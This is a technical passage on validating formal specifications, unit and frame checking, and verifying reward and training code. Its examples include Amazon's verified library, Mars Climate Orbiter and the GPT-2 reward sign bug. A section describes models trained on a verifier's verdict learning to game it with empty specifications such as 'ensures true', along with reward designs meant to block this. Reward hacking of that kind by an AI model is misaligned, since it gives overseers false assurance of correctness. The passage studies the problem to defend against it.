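Mutation testing depends less on somebody's imagination than hand-written examples do. A program makes small changes to the system, one at a time, such as deleting a line or swapping "less than" for "greater than", and the verifier checks each changed version (a *mutant*) against the same specification. If a mutant passes, either the change was harmless or the specification is incomplete. For example, a mutant that sends the lift to the wrong floor but still turns on the grant signal satisfies G(request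 → F grant), because the formula concerns only the signal.

Some mutations don't change a program's results. The array program keeps the largest value so far and replaces it whenever the next element is greater than or equal to it. A mutant that replaces it only when the next element is strictly greater gives identical results, so no correct specification could reject that mutant. A failed proof can also be misleading, because proofs about loops need extra hints from the programmer, and a mutation may break a hint while the specification still allows the mutant's behaviour. An engineer who wants to be sure should look for an input on which the mutant violates the specification.

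The engineer can also change the specification rather than the system. If the lift still passes when "eventually" becomes "within ten steps", the original specification was weaker than what the lift does. That may be fine, but the engineer can now ask the hospital whether it needs the ten-step limit.

### Consequences and second opinions

A good specification should imply some things that nobody wrote into it. For example, the largest element of a one-element array is that element. If the engineer asks a solver to derive this from the weak specification above, the solver will fail and produce a counterexample, such as the array [5] with the result 6.

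Weak specifications also show up when other code depends on them. Huang and colleagues explain that when a program calls the array function, verifiers of this kind rely on the function's specification and don't look at its code. If the specification doesn't guarantee that the result is in the array, a caller that needs this can't be verified, even though both pieces of code are correct.

The most laborious test is to have a second person write the specification from the original words, without seeing the first version. A solver then checks whether each version implies the other. Suppose the second engineer writes G(request → X F grant). The two formulas differ only when the lift is already there as the cart calls and never comes again, which the first formula accepts and the second rejects. Neither engineer is obviously wrong, so they should ask the hospital whether a lift that is already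 waiting counts as a granted request.

### Faults in Amazon's verified library

Experts write faulty specifications often enough for this to matter. In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for faults in a C library of strings, lists, hash tables and other basic parts that underlies much of Amazon Web Services' software. Amazon's engineers had written 169 proofs about the library, covering over 20,000 lines of code, and had published everything. Each proof is a short C program that calls one function on arbitrary inputs, subject to some assumptions, and asserts what must be true afterwards. The tool CBMC then checks every case up to a certain size.

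Priya and colleagues spent a year moving all 169 proofs to another tool, SeaHorn, and 153 of them to a third, KLEE. They describe seven faults, six of them in the specifications or their supporting code.

One fault was in the definition of a valid byte buffer, which has a capacity (the memory reserved) and a length (the part in use). The definition should have required usable memory up to the capacity, but it required this only up to the length. It therefore accepted a buffer with a length of zero, a positive capacity and no memory. Every correct buffer met this definition, so ordinary tests never exposed the fault, and it remained for at least two years. When Priya and colleagues assumed that requests for memory always succeed, their vacuity check showed that some assertions had become vacuous. They then allowed the requests to fail, and one of the proofs failed with a counterexample that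 led them to the faulty definition. Their report prompted Amazon to review all its proofs of this kind, and the review found and fixed many similar problems.

In another proof, somebody had typed "and" where they meant "or". In simplified form, the proof checked its assertion only if a was below b − 5 and at least b + 5. Since no number is both, the proof never checked anything. CBMC's coverage report showed that the line never ran, but apparently nobody acted on it. Coverage reports are easy to ignore because they list many lines that fail to run for legitimate reasons.

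The most instructive fault concerned a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and returns an error if the result is too large. The assertion for the error case tested whether the *sum* was too large. It should have failed when both numbers were 2^32, because their product, 2^64, doesn't fit in 64 bits but their sum does. The check missed this because an engineer had restricted the first number to either zero or the largest possible value to save time, and the assertion is true for both. SeaHorn was fast enough to run without the restriction and produced a counterexample.

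Amazon then corrected the assertion, but Priya and colleagues argue that this may have created a new problem. When CBMC analyzes the library, it replaces the multiplication function with a substitute that relies on CBMC's own overflow test. The corrected assertion relies on the same test, so the proof compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that actually runs.

No single check would have found all six faults. Vacuity checks found one directly and helped with another. Others turned up when Priya and colleagues removed a simplifying assumption or replaced a simplified stand-in with the real function. An ordinary compiler warning about mixing two kinds of string revealed one. The researchers don't know how many faults are left, so there is no error rate. They found only one fault in the library's own code and couldn't tell whether it affects real use, but some of the proofs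 had established much less than Amazon's engineers believed.

### Specifications written by AI

Few people have the expertise to write specifications, so many researchers now have language models do it. The models are good at the grammar of formal languages, but the specifications they write may not capture what was meant.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a format for describing a starting situation and a goal. A conventional planning program can use such a description to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The *Planetarium* benchmark has 145,918 plain-English descriptions, each paired with a correct PDDL version, and covers tasks such as stacking blocks.

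To mark an answer, they needed to decide whether two descriptions define the same problem, which is harder than comparing text. If there are only three blocks and the goal is A on B and B on C, C must be on the table, whether or not the description mentions it. Their algorithm first fills in every fact that must hold once the goal is reached. It then turns each description into a network of objects and facts and checks whether the two networks match exactly. They prove that it finds a match only when the two problems are equivalent.

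GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and a planner could solve 94.4% of its problems, but only 24.8% were correct. In roughly 70% of cases, a planner would have produced a plan for the wrong problem. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of how people specify and verify AI agents, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that the best model with extra training on this benchmark was correct 34.2% of the time. They found a similar pattern in temporal logic: leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time but still often get the meaning wrong.

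GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. The figures of 24.8% and 34.2% both come from one benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. Still, the gap between 94.4% and 24.8% is a good reason not to treat "the planner found a solution" as evidence that the translation was right.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on a related task. Some researchers want to check a language model's mathematical reasoning by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it. This works only if a false step is still false after translation. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, and had GPT-5.2 change each step slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions of each step, and a separate program tried to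 prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had "silently corrected" the error.

In one case, the step assumed that 3^x = 5. The correct version contained the number 45, which is the value of 3^(x+2), and the false version had 51 instead. When a translator called Kimina was given the correct version, it rightly made x a real number (x is about 1.46). In the false version, it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. Anything follows from an assumption that can never hold, so the false step became provable. Checking whether the assumptions can all hold at once would have caught this.

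All four specialised translators silently corrected false steps at high rates. Goedel, the best at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to repair false ones on the three hardest of the four problem sets. Four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) did this considerably less. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialised training is the cause, because it teaches a model to produce statements that have proofs. This seems likely, but the general-purpose models are also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

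The result doesn't depend much on how they made the steps false. With simple mechanical edits, such as changing the last number in a step, the specialised translators ranked in the same order, and Goedel repaired even more errors on the harder problems. But a good score on this benchmark is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

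For program specifications, the usual fallback is expert judgement. *KaPilot* (2026) uses language models to write specifications for Kani, a checker for Rust programs, and acknowledges that a specification can pass Kani and still be incomplete or vacuous. Two of its authors therefore spent more than 30 hours comparing the output with reference specifications by hand, without seeing each other's verdicts. Researchers have also begun to build benchmarks for Verus, another Rust verifier. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) is an environment for evaluating how well AI agents write formal specifications, and *VerusEval* (2026) evaluates AI-written specifications by more than whether the verifier accepts them.

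### Learning to satisfy the verifier

The problem gets worse when developers train a model on the verifier's verdict. A verifier checks that the specification allows everything the program can do, so the easiest way to pass is to write a specification that allows everything. In Dafny, the postcondition "ensures true" does this, and the verifier accepts it for any program that is otherwise sound. Rewarding a model for every accepted specification does not train it to write better ones, just as the reward in CoastRunners did not train the boat to finish the race.

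Huang and colleagues trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs and tried to remove this incentive. Before training, they ran each program on some inputs, recorded the outputs, and had a language model suggest plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. A good specification should reject these. The reward then has four parts:

- 0.05 if the answer contains readable Dafny code
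- 0.15 if the code compiles
- 0.30 if the verifier accepts it
- up to 0.50 for the fraction of wrong outputs that the specification rejects

Even with this reward, "ensures true" earns 0.50 from the first three parts despite rejecting no wrong outputs, while a serious attempt whose proof fails earns only 0.20. A model that is still bad at proofs would learn to write trivial specifications. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to trivial specifications and to answers that alter the program or add unproved assumptions. A list of forbidden phrases can't catch every trivial specification, since "m = m" is as empty as "true", but any it misses still can't earn the last 0.50.

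Re:Form, a system from 2025, instead gives the accuracy reward only if the verifier can prove that the new specification implies a reference specification from the dataset. "Ensures true" fails this test. However, the reward stops improving once the model has matched the reference, and references can be weak. One program in Huang and colleagues' paper searches a list for a name and returns "found" or "not found". The reference requires only that the name is in the list if the program returns "found", so a program that always returned "not found" would satisfy it. The reference rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward wrote a specification that also required "found" when the name was first in the list. This specification rejected five of the eight and already received the full reward. The SpecRL model's specification required "found" exactly when the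 name was in the list, and rejected all eight.

The authors picked that example, and the overall results are more modest. On 232 harder programs held out of training, their largest model produced a specification that passed the verifier, in at least one of eight attempts, for 16.8% of the programs, compared with 11.2% before this training and 14.2% with the Re:Form-style reward. With eight attempts, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%, whereas the Re:Form-style reward lowered it to 20.0%. Despite these improvements, most of the programs had no verified specification, and most of the wrong outputs were still not rejected.

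With a smaller model, Huang and colleagues also tried removing the verifier from the reward. The share of wrong outputs rejected in a single attempt rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed the verifier than before any training. The model had learned to reject too much. In the extreme, a postcondition of "false" rejects every output, right or wrong. The reward therefore has to include both the verifier's check and the rejection of wrong outputs.

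Huang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that their tests treat whatever the program does as correct. If the array program had a bug and returned the second-largest element, the true maximum would count as a wrong output, and a specification that described the bug exactly would get a perfect score. This is a reasonable way to document code that people already trust, but it can't establish what the code was supposed to do.

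### When people weaken the specification

People have the same incentive as the model to weaken a specification so that a proof passes. If a proof fails in the week before a release, the team can repair the code or delete the failing clause from the specification, and the verifier will accept either. Deleting the clause usually takes about a minute, and the team may do it in good faith because the clause looked too strict. The restricted multiplication proof at Amazon shows how an innocent change can weaken a specification.

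A solver can at least detect such changes. After each edit to a specification, the solver can check whether the old version implies the new one and vice versa. If the old version implies the new one but not the reverse, the edit weakened the specification, and the team can require a second person to approve it. For a contract, the team should check the precondition and the postcondition separately, because adding a precondition also weakens what the proof establishes. The reviewer may still approve a bad change, but will know that it isn't routine maintenance.

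### Misunderstandings that everyone shares

Comparing two specifications can't expose a mistake that both share. The other tests have the same limit because they also compare one statement with another. The vacuity check compares a formula with a model, mutation compares it with altered programs, and the hand-written examples test it against somebody's judgment of which runs were good.

Suppose the hospital wants medicine to reach the ward within 30 minutes. The engineer, the colleague who writes the examples, and the one who writes the second specification all take this to mean 30 minutes from when the cart leaves the pharmacy. The requirement is satisfiable and not vacuous, it rejects every late cart in the examples, every harmful mutant fails, and the two specifications are equivalent. But the doctors meant 30 minutes from when they place the order, and the pharmacy often takes 20 minutes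 to fill one. Unless the engineers show the specification to a doctor, in words a doctor can follow, they will discover the mistake only when a patient gets a dose late.

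## Checking units and types where components exchange data

A system can fail because one of its programs doesn't follow a requirement, even when the requirement is correct and everyone agrees on it. NASA lost a spacecraft this way in 1999.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth in December 1998 and reached Mars the following September. It controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its asymmetric solar array gradually sped up the flywheels, so small thrusters had to fire periodically while the wheels slowed down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, and the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to allow for that.

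NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces a unit error to a ground program called SM_FORCES. After each thruster firing, the program calculated the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to the Angular Momentum Desaturation file, which the navigation software read to update the trajectory. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing that delivered 10 pound-force seconds had a true impulse of about 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigation software counted it as 10. The spacecraft's onboard software did the same calculation correctly in metric units.

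Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The last course correction was supposed to bring the spacecraft to 226 km above Mars at its closest approach. In the final week, estimates of that altitude fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival the estimate was 110 km. A later calculation with corrected figures gave 57 km, but the spacecraft could not survive below 80 km. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* puts the cost of the spacecraft at $125 million.

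The interface document stated the right unit, but no program read it. NASA found that the developers hadn't used it properly when they wrote and tested the ground software. Apparently nobody had run an end-to-end test either. Such a test would have run data from a known firing through both programs and compared the result with the right answer. Neither program could detect the fault alone, because a value such as 10 is valid in either unit.

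The same files also had format errors, which the team had to fix because they made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use the repaired files in April 1999, the navigators saw that something was wrong with the figures for the thruster firings. But they could only measure the spacecraft's speed along the line of sight from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. They relied on e-mail rather than the formal system for reporting problems, and nobody resolved the discrepancy before the spacecraft arrived. The team found the unit error on 29 September, six days after the loss.

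### Dimensions as types

An engineer can instead put this information where a compiler will check it. Kennedy, in *Dimension Types*, shows how to do this for a whole programming language. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, while a unit is a scale for measuring it, such as the metre or the foot. The checker represents each dimension by its exponents. In the order length, mass, time, a speed is (1, 0, −1), an acceleration is (1, 0, −2) and a force is (1, 1, −2). It then applies a few rules to every expression:

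- In a sum, a difference or a comparison, both sides must have the same exponents.
- A product adds the exponents of its parts, and a quotient subtracts them.
- A square root halves the exponents.
- Sines, logarithms and exponentials accept only pure numbers, whose exponents are (0, 0, 0).

Suppose the hospital cart calculates its stopping distance from its speed v, its reaction time r and its braking deceleration a:

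stop = v × r + v × v / (2 × a)

The programmer has declared that stop is a length, v is a speed and a is an acceleration, but has declared nothing about r. In the last term, v × v has exponents (2, 0, −2). Dividing by a subtracts (1, 0, −2), which leaves (1, 0, 0), a length. The other term, v × r, must therefore also be a length. If r has unknown exponents (x, y, z), then v × r has (1 + x, y, z − 1), which equals (1, 0, 0) only if r is (0, 0, 1). The checker infers that r is a time.

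If the programmer forgets to square the speed, the last term becomes v / (2 × a), which is a time. The checker can balance the sum by giving r the unusual exponents (−1, 0, 2), but that makes the sum a time, and the compiler rejects the line because stop is declared as a length. Without that declaration, the line would pass, and the checker would report the error only where another line fixed the dimension of r or of the result. A few well-placed declarations are usually enough to catch such errors.

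Kennedy gives an algorithm that infers dimensions by solving linear equations in integers. It always finds the most general answer if one exists, and it can handle functions that work for many dimensions, such as an average. For x² + y³ + z⁵, it infers that x, y and z have dimensions d¹⁵, d¹⁰ and d⁶ for some d, so that each term has dimension d³⁰.

A checker that looks only at dimensions would have missed the Mars Climate Orbiter error. Pound-force seconds and newton-seconds have the same dimensions, with exponents (1, 1, −1), so the checker would accept their sum. It also has to track units. Microsoft's language F#, whose units-of-measure feature builds on Kennedy's work, treats the two units as different types and rejects the sum until the programmer converts one of them. A program can also convert every quantity to the same base units on input. Josopait's *Checking C++ Programs for Dimensional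 Consistency* describes a library that does this, so that 1 metre plus 75 centimetres correctly gives 1.75 metres.

Few programmers use such tools. According to McKeever (2022), scientific programmers told interviewers that unit libraries needed awkward extra notation, slowed their programs and required expensive rewrites. F# avoids the slowdown by doing all its unit checking before the program runs and then discarding the units. Rewriting is harder to avoid in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines of existing code.

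### Finding unit errors in robot and drone code

Some researchers have therefore tried to infer units in unannotated code. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, did this for programs that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework whose components exchange standard messages. By convention, the field for forward velocity in these messages is in metres per second. The researchers spent three or four days listing the units of 246 such fields and functions, and their tool, Phriky-Units, tracks these units through the rest of a program.

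If a program adds a variable with no known unit to a length, Phriky-Units assumes that the sum is a length, because the addition would otherwise be an error. If the program multiplies the variable by a length, the product could have any unit, so the tool marks it as unknown. Phriky-Units found inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source systems, which together had over 900,000 lines of code. Of its high-confidence reports, 87% were real inconsistencies. In one of these, a robot calculated its distance from a goal by adding metres to square metres.

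Phriky-Units checks dimensions but can't distinguish metres from centimetres, and drone software often mixes the two. Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SA4U*, counted over 450 fields in metres and 35 in centimetres in MAVLink, a common message format for drones. They describe a bug in ArduPilot, one of the two most popular open-source drone programs, in a function that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. The function took the current separation in centimetres, subtracted the expected change in metres, and divided the result by 100. If the obstacle is 10 metres away and the gap will shrink by 8 metres, the function returns (1000 − 8) / 100 = 9.92 metres instead of 2 metres.

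The SA4U tool takes some units from the MAVLink definitions and infers others by running the drone in a simulator. A variable that always stays close to the simulated altitude in metres is probably an altitude in metres, and one that stays close to 100 times that number is probably an altitude in centimetres. A variable that holds a value the altitude reaches later is probably a target altitude. SA4U then turns the rules for sums and assignments into constraints and gives them to an SMT solver.

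SA4U found 14 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and its rival PX4. Taylor and colleagues also tested it on six known bugs, and it found five. To estimate the false-alarm rate, they checked its reports for five random files and found that 12 of 32 (about 38%) were wrong. The sample was small and contained duplicates, so the true rate could be quite different. Many developers would accept a 38% false-alarm rate for software that flies, particularly since scanning ArduPilot's 850,000 lines took only 37 minutes.

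Most of the 14 bugs (13 in the paper's text, 12 in its table) involved a frame of reference rather than just a unit. A frame is the origin and set of axes from which a position is measured. ROS convention points the x axis of a robot's body forward, y left and z up, but points a camera image's x axis right, y down and z forward. If a camera on the hospital cart detects a person 2 metres straight ahead, it reports (0, 0, 2). If the brake controller reads this in the body's frame, it places the person 2 metres overhead and the cart keeps going. A unit checker would not detect the error because every number is in metres.

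*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that treats a variable's coordinate frame as part of its type. The tool follows each rotation through the code and compares the final axes with the convention. In one mapping program, it found a rotation from the robot's axis convention to the map software's that the code never reversed.

In 180 ROS projects, PhysFrame reported 190 problems, of which 154 were real, a false-alarm rate of 19%. That rate is much lower than SA4U's, but 121 of the 154 were either missing frame labels or variable names that reversed the two frames. These make code hard to reuse but don't necessarily make a robot misbehave. Incorrect conversion between frames is the fault most likely to hurt someone, and only eight of the 17 reports of it were real. Kate and colleagues reported 52 of the problems to developers, who replied to 18 and accepted 15.

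### Mismatches that programmers intend

A correctly reported mismatch may not be a bug. In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues examined 180 mismatches that Phys had flagged in robot code. Phys, which Kate, Ore and colleagues introduced in *Phys* (2018), extends the approach of Phriky-Units by also guessing units from variable names. Some of the mismatches were mistakes, such as a typo that stored an angle where the message needed a rate of turn. Others were deliberate shortcuts. One programmer used a single constant of 0.1 as the limit on both forward speed and turning speed, which works until somebody changes the constant with only one of them in mind.

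Canelas and colleagues call a third group "paradigmatic", meaning that the mismatch is part of a standard technique. Their main example is a robot that steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds. The code for the left wheel subtracts the turning speed, in radians per second, from the forward speed, in metres per second. They regard this mismatch as inevitable and want tools to recognise the pattern and not report it.

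That seems too lenient. The full formula multiplies the turning speed by half the distance between the wheels, which gives metres per second and removes the mismatch. Leaving that factor out is equivalent to assuming it is 1 metre. On a robot with wheels 40 cm apart, it should be 0.2 metres, so the turning term is five times too large unless another part of the program rescales it. They are right that developers stop reading a tool's warnings if too many are pointless, but this warning points to a missing factor.

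### The unit in a reward's weight

Reward functions often lack a unit in the same way. Suppose a robot has to place an object on a mark, and the programmer sets the reward to minus the miss distance minus 0.1 times the number of seconds taken. Option A misses by 2 metres and takes 40 seconds. Option B misses by 5 metres and takes 5 seconds.

| Distance arrives in | Weight on time | Option A | Option B | Better option |
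|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.1 | −2 − 4 = −6 | −5 − 0.5 = −5.5 | B |
| Centimetres | 0.1 | −200 − 4 = −204 | −500 − 0.5 = −500.5 | A |
| Centimetres | 10 | −200 − 400 = −600 | −500 − 50 = −550 | B |

The 0.1 is in metres per second, though it is written as a pure number, because it sets how much accuracy to give up to save a second. With distances in metres, saving a second justifies 10 centimetres of extra error. If somebody replaces the sensor with one that reports centimetres and leaves the weight alone, saving a second justifies only a millimetre, and the best policy becomes slow because it spends more time on tiny gains in accuracy. Multiplying the *whole* reward by 100 would not have changed the best policy, but the new sensor multiplies only the distance term.

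Nothing crashes when this happens. Training runs normally and the reward goes up, so a developer who sees the sluggish robot will probably blame the learning algorithm or the choice of weight. A dimension checker would have complained even about the original version, since it subtracts a time from a length. To satisfy the checker, the programmer has to declare the weight as 0.1 metres per second. If the checker tracks units as well, the programmer must then convert either the sensor's reading or the weight. Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proves the general result behind this, which is that a program that passes such a checker behaves the same way whichever units it uses. In the table's last row, the weight has changed along with the distance, and both rewards are exactly 100 times what they were in metres. (Other errors in reward code need other checks.)

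Few reward functions get this protection, because the usual machine-learning libraries work on arrays of numbers without units. A sensible substitute is to put the unit in the variable name, as in "time_weight_m_per_s", and to test the reward on a few pairs of outcomes whose ranking people have already agreed on.

### Cents or dollars

When a language model calls a tool, it relies on a schema, a short description of the tool's arguments and their types. If a refund tool has an argument called "amount" that the schema specifies only as an integer, 50 is valid whether the tool expects cents or dollars. If the model enters 50 for a 50-dollar refund but the tool expects cents, the customer receives 50 cents. The reverse mismatch makes the refund 100 times too large.

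The integer type happens to give some protection, because a model that tries to refund 49.99 dollars will get an error. A tool that expects dollars and rejects anything above 200 will stop a model that writes 5,000 for 50 dollars, but no upper limit will stop a refund that is a hundred times too small. heise online's *Learning from software errors* recommends that interface definitions name their units and that teams test them with real data. Naming the argument "amount_cents" is an easy way to show the model which unit to use, though the model may still use the wrong one. A full contract for the tool has to cover much more than units.

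Components can also disagree about things other than units. Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, sorted 228 questions from a ROS help forum into 50 kinds of configuration error and found that existing tools covered only 23 of them. In one case, a component waited for data under the name "imu/data" while the sensor published it under "imu_data", so the data never arrived.

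### Mismatches that dimension checking misses

An angle is an arc length divided by a radius, so it has no dimension. A dimension checker accepts sin(30) whether the programmer means 30 degrees (0.5) or 30 radians (about −0.99). A tool can treat degrees and radians as separate units, but it may then flag correct code. For example, programmers replace sin θ with θ to save time, because the two are almost equal for small angles in radians. Canelas and colleagues found one such case among the mismatches Phys reported.

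Torque and energy have the same dimensions. A torque of 5 newton-metres and an energy of 5 joules both have exponents (2, 1, −2), although adding them is meaningless. McKeever proposes giving quantities names as well as units, so that a checker rejects "torque plus work". His rules drop the name whenever the program multiplies two quantities, because the product is usually a new kind of quantity, and they allow an unnamed quantity to be added to a named one. A program can therefore still add force times distance, which is work, to a torque. To prevent this, he asks programmers to put each multiplication inside a function that declares what it returns.

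Altitudes can be measured from different starting points. A drone 500 metres above sea level is only 50 metres above a plateau that is 450 metres high. If its landing software mistakes altitude above sea level for height above the ground, it will still show 450 metres remaining when the drone hits the plateau. Both altitudes are lengths in metres, measured upwards, so only a label for the frame of reference distinguishes them.

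Neural networks can introduce another mismatch. Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs to a standard range, for example by dividing a distance by the sensor's maximum range, which leaves a number with no unit. If the network was trained with a 10-metre sensor, 0.5 means 5 metres. If that sensor is replaced with a 20-metre one that rescales its own output, 0.5 now means 10 metres, and the cart responds as if an obstacle were half as far away as it is. The opposite swap is much more dangerous, because the cart responds as if the obstacle were twice as far away. The scaling constants are effectively part of the unit, so engineers need to store them with the network and check that the sensor uses the same ones.

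The hardest case is a wrong label at the boundary. A file of numbers has no types, so a program that reads it has to declare their units. Suppose both ground programs for Mars Climate Orbiter had been written in F#. The navigators would have declared the incoming impulses as newton-seconds, because the interface specification required that, and the compiler would have accepted every line. Writing the unit beside each number in the file would have helped if SM_FORCES had generated the label from its own types. But the thruster data originally came from a manufacturer, and if someone had typed a figure in pound-force seconds into a variable declared in newton-seconds, the label in the file would have been wrong too.

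Catching a wrong label requires a second measurement of the same quantity. The spacecraft provided one by calculating its own velocity changes and routinely sending them to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that comparing those figures early on with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

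## Proving the reward code and the software around it

A unit checker accepts −x wherever it accepts x, because changing a number's sign doesn't change its unit. Reward code with a misplaced minus sign can therefore pass every unit check. Researchers at OpenAI made this kind of sign error in 2019, and their training run rewarded the model most for its worst text.

### The sign error in GPT-2's reward

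In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with GPT-2, an early language model that continues a passage of text, and trained it to write continuations that people liked. Human labellers compared several continuations of the same passage and chose the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from those choices to rate any text. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

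R = r − β × d

Here r is the rating, d is how far the text has drifted from what the original GPT-2 would write, and β is a weight. The drift is a logarithm, so a drift of 5 means the text is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely under the new model as under the original. Without the penalty for drift, training tends to find odd strings of words that the reward model happens to rate highly.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because negating the whole formula gives −r + β × d, which rewards text for being unlike ordinary English. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so drifting from ordinary English still lowered the reward. Training therefore kept the text fluent while pushing its rating as low as possible. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit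 text, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text.

The program didn't crash, and the researchers were asleep during the run, so they noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest letting labellers halt training when they see terrible output, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line. That is a sensible precaution, but the bug was in the implementation of a very short formula, and a check could have caught it before training started.

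### A property that catches it

When two texts have the same penalty for drift, the better-rated one should get the higher training reward. To verify this property, an engineer gives an SMT solver the reward code and has it search for two texts with the same penalty where the better-rated one does not get the higher reward.

For the correct formula, the last condition is r_A − βd ≤ r_B − βd, which reduces to r_A ≤ r_B. That contradicts A's better rating, so no such texts exist and the property holds for all ratings, drifts and weights. If the code negates the whole formula, the condition reduces to r_A ≥ r_B instead, and almost any numbers satisfy the conditions. Suppose the solver returns ratings of 2 and −1, a drift of 5 and a weight of 0.1.

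| Version of the code | Reward for A (rated 2) | Reward for B (rated −1) | Text that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: r − βd | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | A |
| Whole formula negated: −r + βd | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | B |
| Only the rating negated: −r − βd | −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | B |

For the negated formula, the solver returns this pair of texts as its counterexample, with rewards of −1.5 and 1.5. Ziegler and colleagues describe their bug only in words, but the third version, which also fails the property, fits what happened better because drift still lowers the reward.

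The choice of property matters. Another reasonable property is that, when two texts have equal ratings, the one with less drift gets the higher reward. The second version fails this check but the third passes, so an engineer who checked only the drift would have missed the bug that kept the text fluent. The engineer could also have used the formula itself as the specification, but someone who misremembered it could make the same mistake in the code and the specification, and the check would still pass. It's hard to misremember whether better text should get more reward.

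One test with a good text and a bad one would have exposed this bug without a proof, because the flipped code fails for every pair of texts with equal drift and different ratings. Proofs are more useful for faults that appear only in some cases. For example, if a programmer caps ratings at 5 to keep training stable, texts rated 8 and 6 get the same reward, and a tester who tries only ratings between −3 and 3 will miss the fault.

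The solver can also find failures that don't matter in practice. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, ratings of 1.0000001 and 1 with a penalty of 1,000 both give a reward of exactly −999, because the format can't store the difference. The engineer can exclude such cases by requiring the property only for ratings that differ by at least 0.001 and penalties of at most 1,000. Relaxing "higher" to "at least as high" would also stop the solver from reporting these failures, but then code that gives every text a reward of zero would pass.

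### Proofs about gradients and learning algorithms

A bug in the training code can undo a correct reward. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the network's weights to increase the reward. If the program changes the weights in the opposite direction, the effect is the same as negating the reward. Smaller gradient errors are harder to notice because the network often still learns, but more slowly or less well.

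*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes Certigrad, a program built to rule out such errors. Selsam and his colleagues wrote it in Lean and proved that the gradients it computes are right on average. The proof concerns the average because the program estimates gradients from random samples. A plausible method can be wrong even on average. Suppose a robot scores 1 if x + θ is above zero and 0 otherwise, where x is random noise and θ is the number to adjust. In almost every sample, a tiny change in θ doesn't affect the score, so the average of the samples' gradients is zero. But raising θ raises the chance of scoring 1. Certigrad's theorem has conditions that exclude cases like this one.

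Selsam and colleagues trained an image-generating network with Certigrad about as well as with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. However, their proof assumes real-number arithmetic, while the program used floating-point arithmetic and a numerical library they hadn't verified. *TorchLean* (2026) tackles this problem with a Lean framework in which the proofs and the running program use the same definition of the network, including the rules for 32-bit rounding.

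In CertRL (2021), Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues proved in Rocq that two reinforcement learning algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, converge to the best policy. Value iteration keeps an estimate of how much reward each state leads to and repeatedly updates it from the estimates for the states that can follow. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount γ. With γ = 0.99, a thousand passes reduce the error to less than 0.005% of its original size.

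Both algorithms need the exact probability of every outcome, which a robot in a corridor doesn't have. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) went further and proved in Lean that Q-learning, which learns from experience instead, converges with probability one under suitable conditions. None of these theorems covers the Python programs that most laboratories run or a large language model learning from human ratings.

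### Testing against an executable specification

For ordinary learning code, a good test suite is more realistic than a proof. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) presents a test suite for temporal-difference methods, which correct an estimate of future reward after each step by comparing it with the next estimate. These methods include Q-learning and SARSA, which are easy to confuse.

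Suppose the current estimate is 4, the step earns a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9, and the program moves its estimate halfway to the new value. The robot can choose between two next actions, which have estimates of 10 and 2, and it explores by taking the second.

- Q-learning uses the best next action. The new value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate rises from 4 to 7.
- SARSA uses the action that the robot actually takes. The new value is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the estimate falls from 4 to 3.4.

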